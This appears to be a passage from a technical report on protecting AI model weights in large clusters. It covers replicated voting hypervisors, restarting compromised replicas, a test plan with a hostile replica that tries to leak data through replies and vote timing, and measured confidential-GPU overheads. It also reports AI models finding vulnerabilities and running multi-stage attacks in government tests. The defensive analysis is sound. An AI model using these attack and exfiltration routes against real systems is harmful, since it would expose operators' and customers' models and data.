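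An exploit typically depends on details of the program it attacks, such as the address of the code it jumps to. An exploit written for one variant may crash another, because that address now holds something else. A crash is much less harmful than a takeover, and the system can restart the crashed replica. Combining techniques for varying the replicas takes care, because two methods that rearrange the same region of memory can conflict and break the program.

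Chun and colleagues conjecture that safety would grow exponentially with the number of replicas, but their paper is a proposal without measurements. Randomization also leaves the program's logic unchanged, so if the original doesn't check who owns an accelerator, none of the variants will either.

This design relies on a trusted hypervisor to keep the virtual machines apart. An attacker who controls the hypervisor controls every replica, so the design cannot protect the example server from a hostile hypervisor. It would be more useful against a compromised controller that runs above the hypervisor, such as a cluster manager, if the operator also spread the replicas over several servers.

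Identical copies are still useful against random hardware faults. In *Microkernel Mechanisms for Improving the Trustworthiness of Commodity Hardware*, Shen and Elphinstone run copies of the seL4 microkernel on separate processor cores. Each copy keeps a running checksum of its important events, and the system halts if the checksums differ. This can catch a bit that a cosmic ray has flipped in one copy, a fault that formal verification of the code does not cover. It would not catch a software bug, because every copy would make the same mistake and produce the same checksum.

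An operator therefore has to look for each kind of sharing separately. The remedies below are proposals for the three hypervisor replicas on the example server.

| What the replicas share | How it could defeat the vote | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | All three follow the same unsafe rule | A separate team writes tests from the security goals, not from the specification |
| Code or a library | One exploit works on all three | Separate implementations, or randomized variants if the budget allows only one |
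| Processor design or firmware | One hardware flaw exposes all three | Processors from different manufacturers |
| Administrator account or update server | One login replaces all the software | Separate accounts, and updates to one replica at a time |
| Power supply or clock | All three stop together | Separate supplies and clocks |

Buying different products is easier when they follow a common standard. Shoker and colleagues give the example of AUTOSAR, a car software standard that several vendors implement. Hypervisors have no equivalent standard for voting on page-table changes, so an operator would have to make three products report each change in the same format before a voter could compare them.

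### Restarting replicas before the attacker gets a second one

An attacker with enough time can compromise even very different replicas one by one. Shoker and colleagues therefore recommend rejuvenation, which means regularly restarting each replica from a clean copy, preferably a different variant.

Suppose the 0.05 chance of compromise applies to a period of 30 days and the risk is constant, so the chance on any one day is about 0.0017. If the operator restarts all the replicas every day, one after another, and each restart removes the attacker completely, the attacker has to take over two replicas within about a day. The chance of this happening at some point in the 30 days is roughly 0.00026, about 28 times lower than without restarts.

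That figure assumes that the attacker has to start from scratch. With a working exploit, the attacker could retake an unchanged replica within seconds. Restarting also doesn't fix a flaw that all the replicas share, and it can't undo the theft of a secret, so the operator has to replace any keys the replica held.

A system can restart a replica when alerts suggest that an attacker controls it, instead of on a fixed schedule. Hammar and Stadler (2024) present one such system, TOLERANCE, in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*. Each replica has a local controller, which receives alerts from intrusion-detection software and updates its estimate of the probability that the replica is compromised.

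For example, suppose the estimate is 0.05, and an alert appears in a given minute with probability 0.8 if the replica is compromised but only 0.1 if it is healthy. After one alert, the estimate rises to:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

A second alert raises the estimate to about 0.77, ignoring any new attack between the two alerts. Hammar and Stadler prove that, under certain assumptions, the best strategy is to restart the replica once the estimate passes a threshold. The threshold rises as the next scheduled restart approaches, because there is less to gain from restarting early.

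The new replica starts in a container that the system picks at random from a list, and copies its data from *f* + 1 other replicas whose data match. A second, system-wide controller adds replicas when too few are healthy. To tolerate *f* compromised replicas while *k* others restart at the same time, the system needs 2*f* + 1 + *k* replicas in total. With one compromised and one restarting, it needs four.

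The researchers ran a replicated web service on a cluster of 13 servers and attacked it with 10 types of intrusion. After taking over a replica, the attacker took part in the protocol normally, stayed silent or sent random messages. The results below are for groups that began with three replicas. The service counts as available while no more than *f* replicas are compromised or crashed.

| Strategy | Available, restarts at least every 15 minutes | Minutes until recovery starts | Available, restarts at least every 25 minutes | Minutes until recovery starts |
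|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOLERANCE | 99% | 1.4 | 99% | 1.4 |
| Fixed schedule | 97% | 6.1 | 93% | 8.6 |
| Fixed schedule, plus new replicas after many alerts | 95% | 5.4 | 94% | 6.6 |
| No restarts (schedule does not apply) | 8% | 1,000 | 8% | 1,000 |

Restarting replicas at all brings the largest gain. With nine replicas, a fixed 15-minute schedule reached 99% and TOLERANCE reached 100%. TOLERANCE's main advantage is speed, which matters for protecting secrets because an attacker can copy a lot in six minutes. When the group began with three replicas, TOLERANCE also restarted them more often than the fixed schedules did.

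The tests probably made detection easier than it would be against a skilled attacker. Many of the intrusions involved brute-force guessing of weak passwords or exploits for flaws that were years old, and such attacks tend to trigger alerts. A quiet attacker with a new exploit might trigger none, so an operator should still restart replicas on a fixed schedule as a backstop. Hammar and Stadler also warn that an attacker could generate false alerts to provoke needless restarts. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), Hammar later remodelled the system as a game between a defender and an attacker.

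TOLERANCE assumes that compromises are independent and that an attacker can never control the local controllers, which a virtualization layer separates from the replicas. That arrangement would have to change for replicas that are themselves hypervisors. A Midir-like server would need a small trusted mechanism beneath each replica to restart it when the other replicas vote to do so. Entries in Midir's error log could serve as alerts, but a compromised replica that voted correctly while copying secrets would leave none.

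### When AI finds the vulnerabilities

Diversity among replicas has worked partly because flaws are hard to find without expertise. An attacker who wanted to defeat three different hypervisors had to find three different flaws, and each might take a skilled team months. AI systems that find vulnerabilities could greatly reduce the work needed to find the second and third.

*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, May 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, comparable to Anthropic's Mythos at this task. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) adds that a preview of Mythos reportedly helped find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, though their severity was not public. It also says that Mythos carried out multi-stage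 attacks on vulnerable networks in the Institute's tests.

These tests did not involve replicated controllers, so applying them to voting is an inference. One effect would be to raise the chance of compromising each replica. If it rose from 0.05 to 0.2, the chance of losing at least two of three would rise from 0.00725 to 0.104. Voting would then cut the risk of relying on one controller only by about half, rather than to about a seventh as it does at 0.05. At 0.5, voting would not reduce the risk at all.

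AI tools could also make replicas more likely to fail together, even if they share no code. Suppose that in one period out of ten, an attacker has an excellent tool and a 0.4 chance of compromising each replica, while in the other nine the chance is about 0.011. The average is still 0.05. But the chance of losing at least two replicas in a given period is about 0.036, five times the figure for independent replicas, because the tool raises the risk to all of them in the same period.

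Defenders can use the same tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* describes weekly events at which British officials used AI models to scan nine departments' public code and then patched what they found. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) covers flaws in a cryptographic library that many products include. Three hypervisors from different vendors could all contain this library, so each flaw defenders fix in it removes a possible common-mode failure.

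The risk is greatest between the discovery of a flaw and the installation of the patch. RUSI similarly argues that the most disruptive effects of automation in general often come during the transition. Diversity makes patching more work, because an operator with three different hypervisors has three products to patch. An operator who can't keep up may be safer with two or three well-maintained variants of one product than with three products that are months out of date.

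An operator should therefore not estimate the group's risk by multiplying the replicas' separate probabilities of compromise. It would be safer to assume that a capable attacker can eventually take over any one replica, and to rely on fast patches and restarts to keep the attacker from controlling two at once.

### Testing with one hostile replica

An operator can test how a group handles one compromised replica by building a hostile version of that replica. The procedure below is a proposal for replicas H0, H1 and H2, and its time limits are starting points. The tests should run on a server without customer data, and the hostile build must never be able to reach a production server.

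| H0's behaviour | Containment | Detection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong:** proposes giving A's accelerator to B, and votes against valid requests | No unauthorized change takes effect, and every valid request succeeds | The log identifies H0 after the first disagreement | The group restarts H0 from a clean copy within 10 minutes |
| **Late:** delays its votes, from just under the timeout to never answering | Requests finish within an agreed limit, such as one timeout more than normal | An alert follows three missed votes, or a lasting rise in delay | H0 catches up from the log, and none of its old votes count |
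| **Conflicting:** sends H1 and H2 different proposals with the same number | At most one proposal takes effect, and H1 and H2 end in the same state | The group keeps both messages as evidence, or the hardware rejects the second | H0 returns with new keys, and the others reject its old ones |

Midir's voter holds one copy of each proposal, so the conflicting messages matter mainly for replicas that vote over a network. On hardware like Midir's, the tester should check that H0 cannot alter a proposal after marking it complete.

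The tester should repeat each case with each replica in turn as the hostile one, both as leader and as follower. If the group is large enough, the tester should also repeat each case while another replica restarts. H0 should also try to change a page table without a vote. To test secrecy, the tester can put a unique marker in A's records and make H0 try to send it out through replies, network connections and the timing of its votes. The test fails if the marker appears anywhere outside the group.

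The recovery system needs a separate test in which the tester floods it with false alerts about healthy replicas. The system passes if it always leaves enough replicas running to form a quorum.

If 10,000 random trials produce no containment failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate for that kind of trial is below about 0.0003. This bound is of little use against an attacker who picks a case that the trials left out. The trials also don't show that the replicas would fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

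The last test exceeds the fault threshold by making both H0 and H1 hostile. The voter will then approve the transfer of A's accelerator to B, and the tester records what the attacker gains. If the accelerator's reset erases A's weights and the key service refuses to release them again, A loses service, but the attacker does not get the model. If B can read the weights, the vote was their only protection, and a single flaw shared by H0 and H1 would be enough to expose them.

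## Working out the cost in a large cluster

When an operator confines the controllers, voting slows privileged operations and encryption slows the movement of data to and from the accelerators. The operator also needs extra hardware for the voting controllers, and staff time to maintain them, investigate their disagreements and approve the rarest operations, which delays other work. Encryption will probably reduce capacity more than voting will, although the evidence on voting comes from a much smaller machine.

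### Slower privileged operations

Suppose a job takes time *T*, and the server spends a share *s* of that time on privileged operations. If voting makes those operations *k* times slower and changes nothing else, the job takes:

(1 − *s*)*T* + *skT* = *T*(1 + *s*(*k* − 1))

The slowdown is therefore 1 + *s*(*k* − 1).

The best available value for *k* is 9.6, the largest slowdown that Gouveia and colleagues report for a voted system call. They measured it on a 50 MHz prototype with three small cores, so *k* on a real AI server could be much higher or lower.

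| Share of time on privileged operations (*s*) | Time per hour without voting | Time that voting adds | Slowdown for *k* = 9.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.6 seconds | 31 seconds | 0.9% |
| 1% | 36 seconds | 5 minutes | 8.6% |
| 5% | 3 minutes | 26 minutes | 43% |

To keep the slowdown below 1%, *s* has to stay below about 0.12%. Nobody appears to have published a value of *s* for an AI server. It is probably tiny while a model generates tokens, because the kernel isn't involved in submitting commands to the GPU.

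Voting adds more delay at startup. Mapping 80 GB of memory in 4 KB pages takes about 21 million table entries. If each entry needed its own vote, and each vote added 0.28 milliseconds as it did for a grant on the Midir prototype, startup would take an extra 98 minutes. With 2 MB pages the delay would be about 12 seconds, and with 1 GB pages about 0.02 seconds. An operator can therefore tolerate a slow voter if each vote covers a large block of memory.

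The formula assumes that the job stops during every vote. If the server can work on other requests in the meantime, the real slowdown is smaller.

The delay of a vote over a network depends on the network and hardly at all on the operation, so *k* is not very useful here. It is simpler to calculate the slowdown as 1 + *rd*, where *r* is the number of operations per second and *d* is the extra delay of each vote in seconds. With a delay of 3 milliseconds, roughly what Diouf and colleagues measured for voting cluster managers, one accelerator assignment per hour would have almost no effect on a job's running time. A thousand page-table changes per second would make the job take four times as long.

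### Slower data movement

Confidential computing encrypts data passing between a protected virtual machine and its GPU. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured the resulting slowdown on an NVIDIA B300, a Blackwell GPU. Matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, but serving throughput (tokens produced per second) fell by 13% to 27% in the paper's main tests.

The loss depended on the workload. Two ordinary models lost 13% and 14%. Two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, lost 25% and 28%. A service with a capped request rate lost only 1%, because the GPU had idle time. One configuration that generated text for a single user ran 2.4 times slower.

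Yin and Wang trace the loss to the connection between the virtual machine and the GPU. They estimate that each transfer takes about 330 microseconds to set up, however little data it carries. Transfers from the same program also run one at a time, so sixteen parallel streams of tiny copies were no faster than one. When a program starts a copy in the background, it is now blocked until the copy finishes.

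vLLM, the serving engine in these tests, makes six small copies of this kind for every step of token generation. In one recording, 1,138 such copies accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds that confidential mode added.

By default, vLLM collects the results of one step while it prepares the next. This normally saves about 3 milliseconds per step, but in confidential mode it added about 4. Turning the feature off raised confidential-mode throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 outside confidential mode. This reduced the throughput loss from 21% to 9%.

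A second fix moves the waiting to a separate thread. In Yin and Wang's table, it raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 normally, which closes about half of the gap. They write that it closes up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the patched system's throughput as a share of normal throughput.

Faster accelerators may increase the relative loss, because they speed up computation but not the encrypted connection. The loss was about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and 26% on the B300, though the two machines ran different versions of vLLM.

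Both authors list addresses at Phala Network, which sells confidential computing. The company has little reason to exaggerate the losses but could benefit from showing that software can fix them, so the fixes need independent confirmation more than the losses do. The B300 figures also come from single runs during a short period of access to the hardware.

### Independent measurements

The most useful check is *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, by Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, a Mozilla subsidiary. They tested two models on an H100 rented from Google Cloud. At a fixed request rate, the ordinary server produced 17.7% more tokens per second than the confidential one with the smaller model and 21.1% more with the larger.

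An average loss can understate the slowdown close to full load. With the larger model, the confidential server reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests, while the ordinary server kept improving until about 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds on the confidential server and 2.9 seconds on the ordinary one. The team advises operators to reserve 15% to 25% more capacity at first, then test with their own traffic.

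Other studies found smaller losses for some workloads. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports losses of 4% to 8% on H100s, which shrink as batch size and input length increase. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on an H200. Larger batches give the GPU more computation for each transfer, so the fixed overhead matters less.

Loading models frequently increases the overhead of confidential mode. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, University of Murcia and IBM Research, 2025) reports tests in which one H100 switched between several models. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, mainly because in confidential mode every switch sends a whole model through an encrypted connection.

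The lowest figures come from another vendor, Confidential.ai. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports losses of 1% to 3% on well-configured B200s and 34% to 39% on a single GPU with unmodified software.

Much of the improvement comes from CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations so that the CPU can submit it once. In a synthetic test, confidential mode added about 12 microseconds to each submission. It made a step with 181 separate submissions take 2.4 times as long, but the same step recorded as one graph took only 4% longer.

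The two vendors disagree about the main cause. Yin and Wang ruled out submission overhead and blamed small copies, whereas Asad and Grunseid emphasize submissions. Their software differed, so both pairs could be right about their own systems. Both pairs agree that moving the wait for each token to a separate thread helps, which makes that fix more credible.

In one unmodified test, confidential mode made the GPU use about 29% more energy per token. Power fell from 687 to 543 watts because the GPU was often idle, but throughput fell proportionally more, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. Asad and Grunseid conclude that confidential mode doesn't increase energy use, which is true of power but not of energy per token.

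### From lost throughput to extra accelerators

A cluster that loses 20% of its throughput needs 25% more accelerators to produce the same output, because the added ones are slower too. If *L* is the fraction of throughput lost, the fraction of extra accelerators needed is *L*/(1 − *L*).

| Measurement | Hardware and work | Throughput lost | Extra accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang | B300, main serving tests | 13% to 27% | 15% to 37% |
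| Wang and colleagues (Anonym) | H100, fixed request rate | 15.0% to 17.5% | 17.7% to 21.1% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100, serving | 4% to 8% | 4% to 9% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100, switching models | 31% to 41% | 45% to 70% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, well configured | 1% to 3% | 1% to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unmodified software | 34% to 39% | 52% to 64% |

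A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need about 15,000 to 37,000 more, based on Yin and Wang's range. Their worst main test, a loss of 27.6%, would require 38,000 more. If the operator could match Asad and Grunseid's best configurations, 1,000 to 3,000 would be enough. The savings would pay for a team of engineers to work only on tuning the serving software. Until that team has results from the operator's own traffic, the Anonym reserve of 15% to 25% is a sensible plan.

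Encrypting the links between accelerators also adds overhead for models that span several of them. Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic, which the H100 sends unencrypted. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on four B200s, encryption cut the speed of direct copies by 11% to 18% and quadrupled the delay of small writes. They report a loss of about 10% for the operation that combines results from all the GPUs, but the speeds in their table, 156 gigabytes per second with encryption and 185 without, imply 16%.

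The effect on users was smaller because most token-generation steps send little data between GPUs. With eight GPUs, the loss from confidential mode fell from 14% for 256-token answers to about 1% for 2,048-token answers. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput and lost 1.5% to confidential mode. Spreading a model over more GPUs than it needs can therefore waste far more capacity than encryption does.

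Training sends more data between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that each training step on eight B200s took 11% to 13% longer with their recommended number format. Lee, Wang and colleagues at the University of Southern California (2025) reported a much larger slowdown in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. Even after tuning, GPT-2-XL trained 3.03 times slower on four confidential GPUs. Every exchange between GPUs needed encryption and a check at both ends, and the number of exchanges grew with the number of GPUs, so adding GPUs would not simply restore the lost speed. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink probably explains much of the difference.

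### How many controllers the cluster needs

With eight accelerators per server, 100,000 accelerators need 12,500 servers. If every server has its own group of three voting controllers, the cluster needs 37,500 controllers. If up to 512 servers share a group, the cluster needs only 25 groups, or 75 controllers in total, but an attacker who takes over a quorum of one group can then reach up to 4,096 accelerators.

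| Servers per group | Groups | Controllers | Accelerators exposed if one quorum falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,500 | 37,500 | 8 |
| 8 | 1,563 | 4,689 | Up to 64 |
| 64 | 196 | 588 | Up to 512 |
| 512 | 25 | 75 | Up to 4,096 |

Even the largest number of controllers may be affordable. Assuming a controller costs 2% as much as an accelerator, 37,500 controllers would cost as much as 750 accelerators, or 0.75% of the cluster's accelerator budget. A controller that needs its own server would cost much more.

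Group size affects how losses are distributed more than it affects the average loss. Suppose each group has a 0.00725 chance of being compromised in a given period, as in the earlier example of three independent replicas, and that groups are also compromised independently. An attacker then reaches an average of 725 accelerators, whether the cluster has one group per server or 25 groups in total. With one group per server, that average is about 91 compromised servers. With 25 groups, there is an 83% chance that no group is compromised and a 17% chance that at least one is, which usually exposes thousands of accelerators at once.

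Small groups are better when each server holds a different customer's data, because each failure affects few customers. They can be worse for a secret that every server holds, such as the weights of one widely deployed model. If nothing else protects the weights, one compromised group is enough to expose them, and 12,500 groups give the attacker many more chances than 25. The operator can also watch 75 controllers much more closely than 37,500.

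The two sizes suit different operations. A group shared by 512 servers has to vote over the network, which is fast enough for placing workloads but not for changing page tables. An operator who wants controllers to vote on both operations would need both kinds of group, for a total of 37,575 controllers.

### Repeating the model's computation

Replicating the controllers does not add any model computation. By contrast, running every computation on three accelerators to catch wrong answers, as in Samsara, would require 300,000 accelerators instead of 100,000. The additional 200,000 would also need servers, electricity and cooling.

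Checking a sample takes much less computation than full replication. If the operator repeats a random 1% of requests on two other accelerators, the extra computation is only 2%. The operator would have a 95% chance of catching a compromised accelerator by the time it had altered about 300 answers, provided the attacker couldn't predict which requests would be checked. Sampling would probably miss an attacker who changed one answer for one important user, so full replication still makes sense for a small number of critical decisions.

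### Accelerators that isolation leaves unused

Isolation can leave GPUs idle. According to Yin and Wang, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for H100-generation hardware gives one customer the whole set of connected GPUs. Two customers who need four GPUs each would then occupy two eight-GPU servers, and half of the GPUs would go unused.

The B300 can divide its eight GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang started two protected virtual machines with four GPUs each on the same server. Both passed attestation, but the team could not run GPU programs on them at the time. A customer who needs five GPUs still has to take eight, which is 60% more.

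NVIDIA's Fabric Manager, the program that creates these groups, runs on the host, and customers cannot yet verify it through attestation. Activating or deactivating a group takes 10 to 20 seconds. A vote of a few milliseconds would add almost nothing to that, so group changes are good candidates for voting.

### When too few controllers are available

A group of three needs two working controllers to approve anything. If each controller is unavailable 1% of the time for independent reasons, the group lacks a quorum whenever at least two are down:

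3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Each group would lack a quorum for about 13 minutes in a 30-day month, whereas a single controller would be unavailable for more than seven hours. But across 12,500 groups, an average of almost four would lack a quorum at any given moment.

Maintenance removes most of this margin. While one controller is down for an update, the other two must both work, and the chance that at least one of them is unavailable is about 2%. A compromised controller that withholds its votes has the same effect. While it remained, the group would lack a quorum for about 14 hours a month, which is worse than having only one honest controller.

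The operator can keep a fourth controller ready to replace the one under maintenance. The group still has three voting members and a quorum of two, but the cluster needs 50,000 controllers instead of 37,500. Giving the fourth controller a vote would be dangerous if the controllers vote over a network and the quorum remains two, because two separate pairs could approve conflicting operations. The operator should approve all four controllers in advance and let the current members vote on each replacement.

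If the quorum is lost, models that are already running can keep serving users as long as they need no new approvals, because existing assignments and page tables remain in place. The cluster can't assign accelerators, move workloads or install firmware until a quorum returns, so if a server fails during that time, its customers may have to wait.

If one controller could act alone in such an emergency, an attacker who controlled one replica could disable the other two and gain full power. However, the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes a US government warning that two-person approval carries risks when safety requires an immediate response. A reasonable compromise is to let a lone controller only remove access temporarily, as with the emergency cut-off described earlier. Anything that grants access should wait for a quorum or for people with a separate emergency key.

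### Staff time and delay

In a large cluster, events that are rare for any one controller can happen every day. If each of 37,500 controllers causes one unexplained disagreement per year, staff have to investigate about 103 every day, which takes nearly 26 working hours at 15 minutes each. With 75 controllers, there would be one about every five days. These rates are assumptions, but they show why the software has to sort most disagreements automatically.

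Updates also take longer. Suppose one controller needs 20 minutes to install an update, restart and catch up. The operator updates only one controller per group at a time, and only 5% of groups at once so that a faulty update cannot stop the whole cluster. The full update then takes 20 batches of three rounds each, or 20 hours. This delay hardly matters for a routine update, but the operator may have to accept larger batches when fixing a flaw that attackers are already using.

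Slow model loading adds to the delay after a reset or a move. With the default software, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a model with about 120 billion parameters into a confidential B300. Their own loader used several encrypted channels in parallel and took 8.4 seconds in its best configuration. If an operator reloads every server once a day, loading takes up 0.33% of the cluster's time with the default software and 0.01% with their loader.

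Human approval takes up little capacity when it is rare. If 1,000 accelerators wait two hours for staff to approve a firmware version, the cluster loses 2,000 of its 72 million accelerator-hours that month. The greater danger is that approvers who receive too many requests start to approve them without checking.

### The years needed to change chips

An operator can change serving software in weeks, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that a chip's security features must be included before tapeout, when the manufacturer sends the design to the factory.

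The closest estimate of how long a voter would take to become common is Petrie and Aarne's 3.7 to 7.9 years for FlexHEG. If work on a voter began in October 2026 and took as long, voters would be common between mid-2030 and late 2034. These dates are only a rough guide, because a voter may be simpler than FlexHEG but also needs new hypervisor software.

Both dates are later than the 2028 or 2029 target for Security Level 5. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach that level within six months of deciding to, but companies can't buy the missing chip features in that time. Until chips have built-in voters, operators can do the voting only outside the chip.

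New accelerators would also arrive gradually, so for several years only some servers in a cluster would have voters. The key service could then send the most valuable weights only to servers whose attestation reports showed a working voter.

### Deciding which operations to vote on

The procedure below is a proposal. It starts from the inventory of controllers and considers one privileged operation at a time.

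1. **Estimate the harm.** Ask what an attacker gains by ordering the operation alone. If the damage stays with the customer who requested it, or encryption already prevents it, a vote is probably unnecessary.
2. **Look for a way around the vote.** If any single controller can still carry out the operation directly, close that route first.
3. **Measure the frequency.** Count the operation during startup, normal service and recovery, because an average over the day can hide a burst of millions.
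4. **Calculate the slowdown.** Multiply the number of operations per second by the extra delay of each vote, and compare the result with a limit such as 1%.
5. **Reduce the number of votes if necessary.** One vote can cover a large block of memory, a batch of servers or a permission that expires after an hour. A broader approval also gives an attacker more if it is wrong.
6. **Choose the group size.** Decide how many accelerators the operator could bear to lose at once, and whether all of them hold the same secret.
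7. **Plan for a missing quorum.** Write down which operations wait, which temporary steps one controller may take, and who holds the emergency key.
8. **Test under load.** Measure again with one controller down and another voting against every request.

The next table applies the fourth step to one server, using illustrative frequencies. The delays are 0.28 milliseconds for a vote on the chip, a figure from the Midir prototype, and 3 milliseconds for a vote over the network.

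| Operation | Frequency | Where the vote happens | Slowdown | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map a 4 KB page for a virtual machine | 1,000 per second | On the chip | 28% | Don't vote on single pages |
| Map a 2 MB block instead | 2 per second | On the chip | 0.06% | Vote, once such chips exist |
| Assign an accelerator | 5 per day | Over the network | Far below 0.001% | Vote |
| Choose a worker for a prompt | 50 per second | Over the network | 15% | Don't vote; limit what each worker can reach |

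Some operations may remain too frequent to vote on and too harmful to leave to one controller. The operator can try to remove them from normal service, for example by fixing memory boundaries at startup, as CRONUS does for devices. But a cluster that reassigns accelerators every few minutes would lose much of its capacity to restarts, and its operator would have to buy separate servers for the customers who need the strongest protection.
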